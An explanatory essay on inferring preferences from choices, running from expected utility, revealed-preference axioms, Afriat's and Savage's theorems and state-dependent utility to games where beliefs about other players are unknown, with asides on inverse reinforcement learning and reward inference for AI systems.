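# Inferring preferences from choices when beliefs about other agents are unknown

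## What does it mean to infer a preference from a choice?

Inferring a preference from a choice means working out what an agent wants from what it does. Economists have a theory of this, called revealed preference, which they use to estimate how much people value a product or would gain from a change in taxes. Computer scientists use a similar method to give machines goals that nobody has managed to write down by hand. Both groups start by assuming that agents tend to choose the option they like best. But a choice also depends on what the agent expects to happen, so both have to account for those expectations.

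Suppose someone skips a staff meeting. She may dislike meetings, or she may like them but expect nobody else to come and prefer working at her desk to sitting alone in a conference room. A colleague who sees only that she is absent cannot tell which explanation is right, even if she stays away for another ten weeks.

### Wants, beliefs and expected utility

Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, has a standard way of separating beliefs from desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the usual view is that an agent's beliefs and desires together determine what she chooses, though some philosophers dispute it. A utility function represents her desires by assigning higher numbers to outcomes she prefers, and probabilities represent her beliefs. Her beliefs about another agent are the probabilities she gives to each action that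 agent might take.

Expected utility combines them. For each action, multiply the utility of every possible outcome by the probability the agent gives it, and add up:

$$EU(a) = \sum_b P(b)\,u(a,b)$$

Here $a$ is the agent's action, $b$ ranges over whatever is outside her control (in this case, what her colleagues do), $P(b)$ is the probability she assigns to $b$, and $u(a,b)$ is the utility of the outcome of $a$ and $b$ together. The theory predicts that she takes the action with the highest total.

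Suppose one explanation of the empty chair is true of Ana and the other of Ben. Both get a utility of 0 from staying at their desks.

| | Utility of attending with others | Utility of attending alone | Probability that others come | Expected utility of attending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1 | −3 | 0.9 | −1.2 |
| Ben | 2 | −3 | 0.3 | −1.5 |

Both totals are below 0, so both stay at their desks. Ana would stay whatever she expected her colleagues to do. Ben would go if he thought the chance of company was above 0.6.

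If only the order of the outcomes matters, any numbers in the right order will do. When chance is involved, the gaps between the numbers matter too, and decision theorists measure them with lotteries. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She can have Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the theorist adjusts the odds until she is indifferent. If that happens when Cardiff has a three-quarters chance, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The zero and unit of the scale are conventional, as they are for temperature.

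The lottery method works because the experimenter announces the odds. But Ben has to judge for himself how likely his colleagues are to turn up, and an observer has to guess what he believed. Someone who assumed that Ben, like Ana, expected a full room would wrongly conclude from his absence that he dislikes meetings.

Many choices are like Ben's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences contrasts picking one of two pieces of candy, which may reflect only a taste, with choosing a course of higher education, which depends on what the student believes the course will lead to. In *Measuring Expectations*, the economist Manski (2004) noted that observed choices may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations. Economists had mostly dealt with this by assuming that people's expectations are objectively correct. Manski thought this had contributed to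 "a crisis of credibility", because researchers had great difficulty defending the assumption.

Inferring beliefs from choices poses a similar problem. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) gives the example of an economist who wants to know what Democrats and Republicans really believe about the next presidential election, to test whether wishful thinking makes their beliefs diverge.

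Their bets would not settle the question, since a Democrat may value winnings differently depending on who takes office. To infer the beliefs, the economist must assume something about the utilities, just as Ben's observer must assume something about Ben's beliefs.

### What unlimited data can settle

Economists call this kind of difficulty an identification problem. The observer usually starts with a choice probability, the observed frequency with which an agent, or a group of similar agents, takes an action in a given situation. If 40 of 200 similar employees attend, the choice probability of attending is 0.2. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that frequencies are needed because people in what looks like the same situation choose differently, even though the theory assumes that each agent takes the best action. Economists attribute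 these differences to circumstances that the agent can see and the observer cannot.

Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict exactly the same data. Ana's row and Ben's row are observationally equivalent if the data consist of attendance in ordinary weeks. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, call a feature of a model identifiable when it is the same in all observationally equivalent versions of the model. So an observer may be able to identify one feature of an agent's preferences but not the others. Terminology in this area varies widely, and Lewbel (2019), in *The Identification Zoo*, counts over two dozen terms for identification. The word "unlimited" matters in the definition above because having a small sample is a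 separate problem, which more observations can fix.

Partial identification means that the data narrow a quantity to a set of values without determining it exactly. Suppose the observer knows that Ben assigns a probability of 0.3 to others attending, and that attending alone is worth −3 to him. Let $x$ be the unknown utility of attending with others. Ben's absence implies that his expected utility from attending, $0.3x - 2.1$, is at most 0, so $x$ is at most 7. This bound is weak, and it depends on knowing Ben's belief. If the observer doesn't know that belief, his absence puts no upper limit on $x$, because however large $x$ is, a low enough probability of company would keep him at his desk.

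Extra assumptions can shrink the set to a single value. But Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, stresses that when assumptions are only just strong enough to single out one answer, the data cannot test them. A rival set of assumptions fits the same data equally well and yields a different answer. If one observer assumes that Ben expects a full room and another assumes that he expects an empty one, the attendance sheet will be consistent with both assumptions.

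### Choices that unfold over time

A single meeting is a one-off decision. Much of the work on machines concerns agents that act again and again, where each action changes the situation they face next. The standard description is a Markov decision process, which has the following parts:

- a set of states $s$, the situations the agent can be in
- a set of actions $a$
- a reward function $r(s,a)$, which is a utility function that scores states and actions over time
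- transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$
- a discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so that any history that matters has to go into the description of the state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. (Economists more often use the word for a government measure such as a tax.) An ideally rational agent follows the policy that maximises the expected value of

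$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t\, r(s_t,a_t)$$

which is expected utility again, now summed over a stream of rewards.

Reinforcement learning is a way to learn a good policy for a given reward function by trial and error, while inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. This inference requires an assumption about how the agent gets from rewards to actions, most often that it acts optimally or nearly so.

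Beliefs about others still matter in this setting, though they are easier to overlook. When the next state depends on someone else's move, the agent's expectations about that person are part of the transition probabilities. In chess, for example, the position a player faces next depends on the opponent's reply. An observer who uses the true probabilities when the agent was acting on different ones makes the same mistake as Ben's observer.

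### What inferred preferences are for

People often want only to predict what someone will do if circumstances stay the same, and that doesn't require inferring preferences. If the meetings go on as before, twenty weeks of absence are a good reason to expect a twenty-first, whether the absentee is Ana or Ben. Heckman describes forecasting the effects of a government measure that has already been in place as "just a table look-up exercise", provided one can adjust for unrelated changes in circumstances. Similarly, imitation learning in machine learning copies an agent's policy from examples without assuming that the agent has any goal.

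An observer can predict a person's behaviour perfectly without knowing their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows a human's whole policy. This observer can predict every action and has nothing more to learn by watching, but still doesn't know what reward function lies behind the policy. Three uses of inferred preferences depend on knowing the reward function.

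Preferences are needed to judge welfare, that is, whether a change leaves people better or worse off. Ana and Ben have identical attendance records, but cancelling the meeting would be a kindness to Ana, while Ben would lose something he might have enjoyed. He would gain more from a message telling him who is coming. Rawat and Rust describe a larger example, work by Gillingham and colleagues on Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied too little for past data to show the effects of a cut. The researchers therefore estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, and computed how the market would settle under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Of these three claims, only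 the one about welfare would require preferences however much behaviour had been recorded.

Even correctly inferred preferences are an imperfect guide to welfare, because people sometimes want things out of misinformation, for the sake of others, or on principle. Someone who goes to a dull meeting out of loyalty to the organiser reveals a preference for going, even though she hardly benefits from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences concludes that it does not seem possible to tie preferences tightly to both choice and the chooser's own welfare.

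Inferred preferences also help predict behaviour in new conditions. Suppose the organiser circulates a list of people who have promised to come, and everyone's probability of company rises to 0.9. Ben's expected utility of attending becomes 1.5 and he goes, while Ana's choice does not change. The two explanations fitted the old data equally well, so that data could not have shown which one to trust, but they now predict different choices. The economist Jacob Marschak made the classic case for this use in 1953, with the example of a tax that nobody had yet tried. Buyers have faced changes in price, and a tax changes the price they pay, so an economist who knows how demand depends on price can work out how they will respond. Heckman points out that knowing the preferences is not enough without some link like this between the new measure and past variation.

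Predicting a choice does not always require a full account of what people want. *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* (Heckman, 2010) takes from Marschak the maxim that many practical questions require only certain combinations of the underlying quantities, which are often much easier to identify than each quantity separately. For example, to predict that Ben will respond to the list, one needs to know only that his threshold is below 0.9, not whether company is worth 2 or 20 to him.

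*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models built on preferences predict better in new conditions. It compared two models of preferences under risk with two flexible machine-learning methods that assume nothing about preferences. Each was used to predict the sure sum that a person would find exactly as good as a given lottery with two possible prizes. The flexible methods were slightly better for most pools of subjects when trained and tested on the same pool, but they were less dependable when trained on some pools and tested on another. The researchers divided each method's error in the new pool by the lowest error achievable there, so a ratio of 1 is about as good as possible. The 5th and 95th percentiles of this ratio were 1.02 and 2.62 for the leading preference model, and 1.02 and 6.42 for a random forest, one of the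 flexible methods.

The gap nearly disappeared when Andrews and colleagues looked only at subject pools that had faced the same lotteries. So the flexible methods seem to have done poorly more because the choice problems were new than because the people were, and new choice problems are where one would expect a model of preferences to help. The test favored such models, though, because the lotteries came with stated odds and nobody had to guess what the subjects believed. Results outside the laboratory have been less encouraging. Heckman concluded in 1999 that attempts to estimate stable underlying quantities from economic data had had mixed success at best.

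The last use of inferred preferences is to give an AI system a human's goals. For many tasks, no one knows how to write the reward function. Rawat and Rust borrow the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Copying a human's policy avoids this problem but carries over the human's limits. A machine that copied Ben would skip the meeting even in weeks when it could detect that the room was full. Armstrong and Mindermann prefer a reward function to a copied policy when the machine has to do better than the human or work in a new environment, or when people need to interpret what it is doing. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Engineers used 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, which covers the trade-offs travellers make between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved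 a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Rawat and Rust note that reward functions that explain an agent's past behaviour equally well can imply different behaviour once the environment changes. A good fit to past behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee that a machine has inferred the right reward function, and a mistake won't show until the environment changes.

Two gaps in an observer's knowledge hinder all these uses. When an outcome depends on other agents and the observer does not know what the chooser expected of them, different preferences can produce identical behaviour. When the observer does not know how rational the chooser is, the same behaviour can come from quite different reward functions, each paired with a different planner, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for whatever turns an agent's rewards into its actions.

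## When do choices reveal the preferences of a person acting alone?

In the simplest case, a shopper fills a basket, nobody else affects what she gets, and the economist studying her receipts assumes that she knows what each product contains and buys the basket she likes best. Between 1938 and 1982, economists worked out what they could infer about preferences from such receipts.

### The weak, strong and generalised axioms

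Paul Samuelson began this work in 1938. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), economists widely believed that utility could not be measured, and Samuelson wanted to eliminate it by deriving the laws of demand from purchases alone. Under his condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who buys one bundle of goods when she could afford another never buys the second when she can afford the first. Philosophers still argue about whether a preference is anything more than a pattern of choices.

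A shopper buys honey and jam, and (4,1) stands for four jars of honey and one of jam. On her first trip, honey costs 2 and jam costs 1. She buys (4,1) for 9, although (1,4) would have cost only 6. On her second trip, honey costs 1 and jam costs 2, and she breaks the weak axiom by buying (1,4) for 9 when (4,1) would have cost only 6.

No utility function $U$ that rises with both goods can explain these purchases. On the first trip she could have had (2,5), which also costs 9 and has more of everything than (1,4). If she bought what she liked best, then

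$$U(4,1) \ge U(2,5) > U(1,4)$$

On the second trip she could have had (5,2) for 9, so

$$U(1,4) \ge U(5,2) > U(4,1)$$

and the two lines contradict each other. The argument depends on more being better. Without some restriction of that kind no purchases could ever count as evidence against utility maximisation, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out, because someone who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything.

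With two goods the weak axiom is enough to rule out every inconsistency of this sort. With three it isn't. Let the bundles be A = (2,1,0), B = (0,2,1) and C = (1,0,2), and suppose the shopper spends 7 each week:

| Week | Prices | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3,1,3) | 7 | 5 | 9 | A |
| 2 | (3,3,1) | 9 | 7 | 5 | B |
| 3 | (1,3,3) | 5 | 9 | 7 | C |

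A person can satisfy Samuelson's weak axiom, never reversing a choice between two bundles, and still reveal that she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function can rank the bundles that way. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom of 1950 rules out such cycles of any length.

Houthakker's extension of the axiom also implies a symmetry in demand. If a shopper maximises utility, and someone compensates her for the loss of buying power whenever a price rises, then a small rise in the price of honey changes her purchases of jam by as much as an equal rise in the price of jam changes her purchases of honey. Beck notes that Samuelson's weak axiom does not imply this symmetry, and that in 1938 Samuelson could not see that it was an important problem. Because Houthakker's axiom does imply it, his axiom has the same consequences for demand as utility theory.

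The strong axiom is a little too strict because it doesn't allow ties. Someone who likes (4,1) and (1,4) equally might buy one on Monday and the other on Tuesday when both goods cost 1. This is sensible, but it breaks the weak and strong axioms. The generalised axiom, which Hal Varian formulated in 1982, allows it because a cycle counts as a violation only if at least one of the bundles she passed over was strictly cheaper than the one she bought. Purchases that satisfy the strong axiom fit a utility function with exactly one best bundle in every budget, whereas the generalised axiom allows several.

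### What Afriat's theorem guarantees

An economist never has more than a finite list of purchases. For such lists, Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, which appeared in a journal in 1967, showed how to build a utility function. In the modern statement that Dziewulski and colleagues give, a finite list satisfies the generalised axiom if and only if some continuous, concave utility function that rises with every good explains it. ("Concave" means, roughly, that extra goods add less and less.)

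The proof turns on finding a number $u_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$ for each purchase $x_t$ at prices $p_t$, such that for every pair of purchases

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t\cdot(x_s - x_t)$$

Here $u_t$ stands for the utility of purchase $t$, and $\lambda_t$ for what a little more money would have been worth to the shopper on that trip. The generalised axiom is exactly the condition under which such numbers exist, and a computer can find them quickly by linear programming. The utility function is then

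$$U(x) = \min_t \left[\, u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t\cdot(x - x_t)\,\right]$$

Suppose a more consistent shopper buys (1,4) for 6 at prices (2,1), and (4,1) for 6 at prices (1,2). Each time the other bundle would have cost 9. Setting both $u$'s to 0 and both $\lambda$'s to 1 satisfies the inequalities, and gives

$$U(x_1,x_2) = \min\,[\,2x_1+x_2-6,\;\; x_1+2x_2-6\,]$$

On the first trip, every bundle she could afford makes the first expression 0 or less, so none has a utility above 0. The bundle she bought has a utility of 0. The same reasoning applies to the second trip.

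Other numbers work too. With $\lambda$'s of 1, the utility of the second purchase can be anything from 3 below that of the first to 3 above it. The receipts are consistent with her preferring (4,1), preferring (1,4), or not caring which she has, because she never bought either when she could have afforded the other. So Afriat's theorem shows that some utility function fits her purchases, but not which one is hers. A finite list of purchases also can't show that her utility function isn't concave, since any list that fits an increasing function also fits a concave one.

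Observing more purchases at more prices narrows the set of preferences that could explain them. If preferences are regular enough, choices from every possible budget determine the person's whole ranking of bundles. Measuring the gaps in utility between bundles still requires observing choices between lotteries.

Real shoppers often break the axioms slightly. Afriat proposed measuring by how much by shrinking every budget by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear. For the first shopper, that happens when her budget of 9 has shrunk to 6, so her score is two thirds. She may be choosing well but wasting up to a third of her money, or something about the jars may have changed between the two trips.

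### What the shopper has to know

All these results treat a bundle as something the shopper simply gets. Beck points out that models of consumer choice usually don't represent beliefs, because they assume people have all the relevant information about what they are buying. He borrows an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. An observer who concluded that Sam likes wasabi would make poor predictions about Sam's next meal.

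False beliefs can also make a person's choices contradict each other when her tastes have not changed. Suppose that between her two trips the first shopper read that the honey was mostly syrup. She wanted real honey all along, and her purchases break the weak axiom only because the economist treats "a jar of honey" as the same thing on both days. But a shopper who holds the same false belief about the honey every week will satisfy every axiom, and Afriat's method will yield a utility function that ranks the jars by their labels, not their contents. If she learns what is in the jars, that function will stop predicting what she buys.

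### Savage's theorem

If people choose without knowing exactly what they will get, an observer has to infer both their beliefs and how much they value each outcome. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both from preferences among acts. An act assigns a consequence to every state. States are the ways the world might turn out (including, in a game, what the other players do), and consequences are what the agent ends up with. For instance, carrying an umbrella keeps the agent dry if it rains and burdens them if it doesn't.

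Savage's method starts with bets. An observer offers someone a choice between £10 if it rains tomorrow and £10 if a certain team wins. If she takes the bet on rain, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. To turn such comparisons into numbers, the observer offers her bets on rain against bets on events that divide the possibilities finely. Ten tosses of a coin she considers fair can come out in 1,024 ways. If she prefers a bet on rain to a bet on a set of 306 of these sequences, but prefers a bet on 307 of them to a bet on rain, her probability of rain is between 0.298 and 0.300. Once the observer has her probabilities, every act is a lottery with known odds, so the observer can measure her utilities as if an experimenter had announced the odds.

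Savage listed conditions on preferences under which this works for every event and every consequence. Anyone whose preferences satisfy them ranks acts by expected utility. The utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The usual claim, as stated in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (Karni 2008), is that the probability is unique given the utility function.

Savage's approach requires an enormous range of choices. It assumes infinitely many states and an agent who can rank every act, meaning every possible assignment of consequences to states. Even ten states and three consequences give 59,049 acts, and many of them could never be offered, such as one that leaves the agent dry in a downpour with no umbrella. In 1963, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann needed only a finite number of states, but their consequences are lotteries with stated odds, so the observer must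 again be able to announce some probabilities.

In 2015 Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found a counterpart to Afriat's theorem, a condition that a finite list of choices satisfies exactly when one belief and one concave utility function for money explain them all. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using this condition to evaluate AI models. Suppose an investor buys claims that pay in one of two states. When a pound in state 1 costs 2 and a pound in state 2 costs 1, she buys 4 pounds for state 1 and 1 pound for state 2. Later, with more to spend and the prices swapped, she buys 5 for state 1 and 10 for state 2. Her choices satisfy the generalised axiom, because she could not have afforded the second bundle the first time. But no single belief and concave utility function explains both. The first time, she paid double for money in the state where she would already have more, so with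 concave utility she must think state 1 at least twice as likely as state 2. Her later choice implies that she thinks state 2 at least twice as likely as state 1.

That conclusion assumes that a pound is worth the same to her in both states. If its value can decline differently in each state, an observer can explain both purchases with a single belief.

### When utility depends on the state

Even when someone satisfies all of Savage's conditions, her choices do not determine her probabilities. Suppose one observer concludes that she gives two states probabilities of 0.5 each, and that $x$ pounds have a utility of $x$ in either state. Another concludes that her probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and that $x$ pounds have a utility of $x/1.6$ in state 1 and $x/0.4$ in state 2. Both observers predict the same choices, because probability times utility is $0.5x$ in each state on either account.

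| Pounds in state 1, pounds in state 2 | Expected utility with (0.5, 0.5) | Expected utility with (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.8 × 6.25 = 5 |
| 0, 10 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.2 × 25 = 5 |
| 4, 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 |

The two accounts agree on every act, so no choice between acts could ever favour one over the other. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general recipe. Starting from probabilities $p$ and a utility function $u$, take any other probabilities $q$ that rule out no state, and replace $u$ with

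$$u_s(x) = \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(x)$$

Multiplying by $q(s)$ gives back $p(s)u(x)$, and only that product affects her choices. The observer can still identify how she compares outcomes within a state. For example, in both accounts above, a gain of 10 pounds in state 1 is worth twice as much as a gain of 5. But the observer cannot tell whether she cares more about money in state 2 or thinks state 2 is more likely. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) derives the same result for choices that also depend on what would have happened under a different decision.

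Two of Savage's axioms restrict how a person's tastes can vary with the state. One requires her to rank consequences the same way in every state, which excludes someone who likes umbrellas in the rain and dislikes them in the sun. The other requires that her choice of which event to bet on not depend on the size of the prize. Neither axiom rules out multiplying all the utilities in a state by the same positive number. Savage's probabilities are unique only because he assumed that a consequence has the same utility in every state, and Karni calls this assumption a convention that choices can never refute.

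In an example Baccelli adapts from Mark Schervish and colleagues, the convention gives one person two different probabilities for the same event. Suppose a dollar will be worth one euro if the event happens and half a euro if it doesn't. She is indifferent between winning 100 dollars if it happens and 100 dollars if it doesn't. If dollars have the same utility either way, she thinks the event has a probability of one half. In euros, she is indifferent between winning 100 if it happens and 50 if it doesn't. If utility is proportional to euros in both cases, her probability is one third. Her choices don't show which currency to use.

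Aumann raised the problem with Savage in a letter, using the case of a man whose wife is seriously ill. Savage replied that the problem was serious, but "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along". Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, reverses the roles and adds numbers. A man is paralysed and may or may not recover within the year. His wife is indifferent about paying £10,000 for insurance that pays £100,000 if he doesn't recover (Tsakas uses dollars). If money is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think he has a 90 per cent chance of recovery. But she loves him, and might enjoy money more if he were well. Her indifference then implies that she puts his chance of recovery at about 82 per cent if she would enjoy money twice as much, or 50 per cent if she would enjoy it nine times as much.

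Some theorists have thought the problem harmless because any of the accounts will do if they all predict the same behaviour. Tsakas agrees about the wife's insurance, but predicting whether she will book a holiday for next summer requires knowing what she really expects. The mistake can also cost money. Karni describes an insurer who has the right account of a client's present choices but the wrong probabilities. When new information requires a change to the policy, the insurer may offer one that the client will accept but that gives her the wrong incentives to take care.

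### Ways of separating belief from utility

Jacques Drèze, who published his approach in 1961, looked for people who can influence which state comes about. The idea is easiest to see with the numbers above. Whoever rescales the utilities must divide each probability by the corresponding factor, and the results have to add up to 1. For the belief (0.5, 0.5), this means finding $z_1$ and $z_2$ with

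$$0.5z_1 + 0.5z_2 = 1$$

and 1.6 and 0.4 will do, as will many other pairs. Now suppose that with a different act she would exert herself and make the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The same factors must also satisfy

$$0.8z_1 + 0.2z_2 = 1$$

and only $z_1 = z_2 = 1$ satisfies both. Baccelli proves the general version, in which the observer needs as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states. He has to assume that her influence costs her nothing, or at least the same whatever she does, and that the value of a consequence doesn't depend on the act that led to it.

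Drèze thought that an observer could define a person's probability for an event precisely only if she chose that probability herself. This is an odd result for a theory of belief, and it is little use for events she can't influence, such as the weather. Baccelli found that the same algebra helps with some people who have no influence over events, provided they don't maximise expected utility. For example, a very cautious person might judge each act by the least favourable of several probabilities she considers reasonable. She then uses different probabilities for different acts, as if she had changed them. *A Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility* (Hill, 2019) also works outside expected utility, with a model that allows for imprecise beliefs, imprecise tastes and state dependence together. Baccelli concludes that the problem remains for standard expected-utility maximisers who can't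 influence events.

Karni's own solution uses more kinds of choice. His agent can take actions that affect her health, such as dieting, can bet on her future health by buying insurance, and can make both decisions depend on the result of a blood test. The observer looks for a bet that exactly compensates her for being ill. With this bet, she no longer cares how likely illness is, so a worrying test result doesn't change how strongly she prefers one diet to another. The observer can detect this in her choices, and so can identify the bet without assuming which payments have constant utility. However, the observer must know how she would rank complete plans, which specify an action and a bet for each test result.

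Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, uses the frequencies of many choices. For example, a manager may reject most applicants from some group because she thinks they are less able, or because she would dislike hiring them even if they were good. Lu showed that an observer can separate these two reasons by comparing how often she makes each choice under two information conditions, one strictly more informative than the other. One condition is enough if the observer knows how the information relates to the truth. Lu suggests applications to hiring, loan approvals and medical advice, where there are many similar decisions to count. But as Tsakas points out, the paralysed man will recover or fail to recover only once, so his case provides no frequencies to compare.

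Tsakas's method is meant for such one-off events. The husband joins a drug trial, and his wife knows that he has a 50 per cent chance of receiving the drug but not whether he got it. She cares a lot whether he recovers, but once she knows the outcome, she has no reason to care which pill he took, so bets on the pill can reveal her beliefs about it. Suppose she bets as if the chance that he had the drug is 0.8 if he recovers and 0.4 if he doesn't. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, these must average 0.5, so she must give recovery a probability of 0.25. If he recovers, she thinks there is a 0.2 chance that he had the placebo, so she gives recovery on the placebo a probability of 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. Since he has a 50 per cent chance of being on the placebo, she must think that his chance of recovery without the drug is 0.05/0.5, or 10 per cent.

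The method still relies on assumptions that her choices between bets cannot test. She must have no stake in the pill itself, must believe the announced figure of 50 per cent, and must think that a placebo does not change his chances. Tsakas argues that these assumptions are much easier to defend than the assumption that she values money equally whether or not her husband can walk.

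## What do choices in a game reveal when beliefs about the others are unknown?

In economics, a game is any situation in which what one agent gets depends on what other agents do. The observer usually sees only what each player did. Savage's method rarely helps here, because data such as attendance sheets and sales figures contain no bets on what the other players will do.

### One equation with three unknowns

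Dina and Omar share an office, and every Friday each decides whether to go in or work from home without knowing what the other will do. Write 1 for going in and 0 for staying at home, and let $u(x,y)$ be Dina's utility when she does $x$ and Omar does $y$. She thinks Omar will go in with probability $B$. She also has private reasons that vary from week to week, such as a cold or a delivery, which add $\varepsilon_1$ to the utility of going in and $\varepsilon_0$ to the utility of staying at home. Neither Omar nor the observer can see these taste shocks. In this set-up, which follows Aguirregabiria and Xie (2016), in *Identification of Biased Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data*, Dina goes in if

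$$(1-B)\,u(1,0) + B\,u(1,1) + \varepsilon_1 \;\ge\; (1-B)\,u(0,0) + B\,u(0,1) + \varepsilon_0$$

Let $a$ be her gain from going in if Omar stays at home, and let $b$ be how much that gain rises if Omar goes in:

$$a = u(1,0)-u(0,0), \qquad b = [u(1,1)-u(0,1)] - [u(1,0)-u(0,0)]$$

Then she goes in when $a + bB \ge \varepsilon_0 - \varepsilon_1$. If $F(x)$ is the probability that the difference between the shocks is at most $x$, her choice probability is

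$$P = F(a + bB)$$

With enough Fridays the observer can learn $P$ exactly. Suppose the observer also knows $F$, and that it has the common logit form $F(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which fixes the unit of utility. If Dina goes in on 60 per cent of Fridays, then

$$a + bB = \ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$$

This is one equation, and $a$, $b$ and $B$ are all unknown. Here are two of its solutions, with the beliefs rounded:

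| | $a$ | $b$ | $B$ | $P$ | $P$ if she learns that Omar will go in with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina wants company | −2 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Dina wants the office to herself | 2 | −4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

The utility function in the second row can be the exact negative of the one in the first, yet Dina's attendance record is the same in both. Someone who wanted to do Dina a favour and had only that record to go on couldn't tell whether to encourage Omar to come in or to keep him away.

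Negating the utility function doesn't always work, because the belief it requires, $-2a/b - B$, has to be between 0 and 1. But there are many other solutions. For example, Dina may not care whether Omar is there ($b = 0$) and slightly prefer the office ($a = 0.405$). In general, any $a$ and $b$ fit the choice probability under some belief, as long as 0.405 lies between $a$ and $a+b$. So the observer can conclude from the choice probability only that going in is worth at least 0.405 to Dina in one of the two cases, Omar present or Omar absent, and at most 0.405 in the other.

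Knowing her belief would help but would not be enough. Even if the observer knew she correctly expected Omar to go in on 60 per cent of Fridays, there would still be one equation, $a + 0.6b = 0.405$, for two unknowns. Aguirregabiria and Xie note that researchers who study markets usually assume equilibrium beliefs, while those who run experiments often assume utility equals the money at stake.

Longer records of behaviour don't remove the problem if beliefs can change over time. Zambrano, in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*, showed that when an observer knows nothing about an agent's payoffs or beliefs, any sequence of actions could have come from someone maximising expected utility. Observing more people may not help either. Deb and Renou (2021) found that if each person may have private information, an observer can explain any record of their choices even while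 assuming they all have the same utility function, because the observer can attribute any difference in their choices to a difference in what they had learnt.

### How a rational player can seem inconsistent

A rational player in a game can reverse a choice in a way that would violate the weak axiom if a shopper did it, so a reversal doesn't show that the player is irrational. Suppose Row chooses among actions A, B and C while Column chooses between L and R. The table gives Row's payoffs, in units of utility, and Column's preferences.

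| Row's action | Row's payoff if Column plays L | Row's payoff if Column plays R | Column prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | L |
| B | 1 | 2 | R |
| C | 4 | 1 | R |

Suppose Row can at first choose only A or B. If Row expects L, A is the better choice, and if Column expects A, L is the better choice. So Row may well take A.

Now C becomes available. C gives Row one unit more than A whatever Column does, so Row no longer has a reason to play A. Column can work this out and plays R, which Column prefers against both B and C. Row can work that out too and plays B, which gives Row 2 against R, while C gives only 1.

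An observer who records only Row's menus and choices sees Row take A when B was available, and then take B when A was available. These choices violate the weak axiom, although Row's utility function never changed and Row made the best choice both times. Nobody chose C, but its presence changed what Column would do, and therefore what Row could expect from A.

The contradiction disappears if the observer also records Column's actions. Row consistently chose A with L over B with L, and later B with R over A with R. The mistake was to treat A as the same option on both occasions, as the economist did with the jars of honey. But in a game, recording Column's actions is not always enough, because players act on what they expect others to do. If Row had wrongly expected L on some occasion, the list of outcomes would be misleading too.

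### What choices rule out whatever a player believes

An observer can draw some conclusions without assuming anything about beliefs. An action is strictly dominated if some alternative does better whatever the others do, as C does better than A. A rational player never takes such an action. So if Row is rational, an observer who sees Row take an action can rule out every utility function under which that action is strictly dominated.

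The observer can rule out more by also considering mixtures, in which Row chooses at random between several actions. Suppose Row's payoffs against Column's actions L and R are (3, 0) from X, (0, 3) from Y and (1, 1) from Z. Neither X nor Y dominates Z, but tossing a coin between them gives an average of 1.5 against either L or R. Z therefore can't be the best choice under any belief, because X gives an expected payoff of at least 1.5 if Row thinks L is at least as likely as R, and Y does otherwise. If Z gave (2, 2) instead, it would be the best choice for anyone who assigned L a probability between one third and two thirds.

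Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, proved that in a finite game an action is a best response to some belief exactly when no action or mixture strictly dominates it. The reason is easiest to see on a graph that plots each action as a point, with its payoff against L on the horizontal axis and its payoff against R on the vertical axis. The mixtures fill in the shape between the points. Each belief corresponds to a direction between straight up and straight right, and the best response is the point farthest in that direction. If a point is never the farthest, some other point in the shape lies above it and to its right, and that point is an action or mixture that does better against both L and R.

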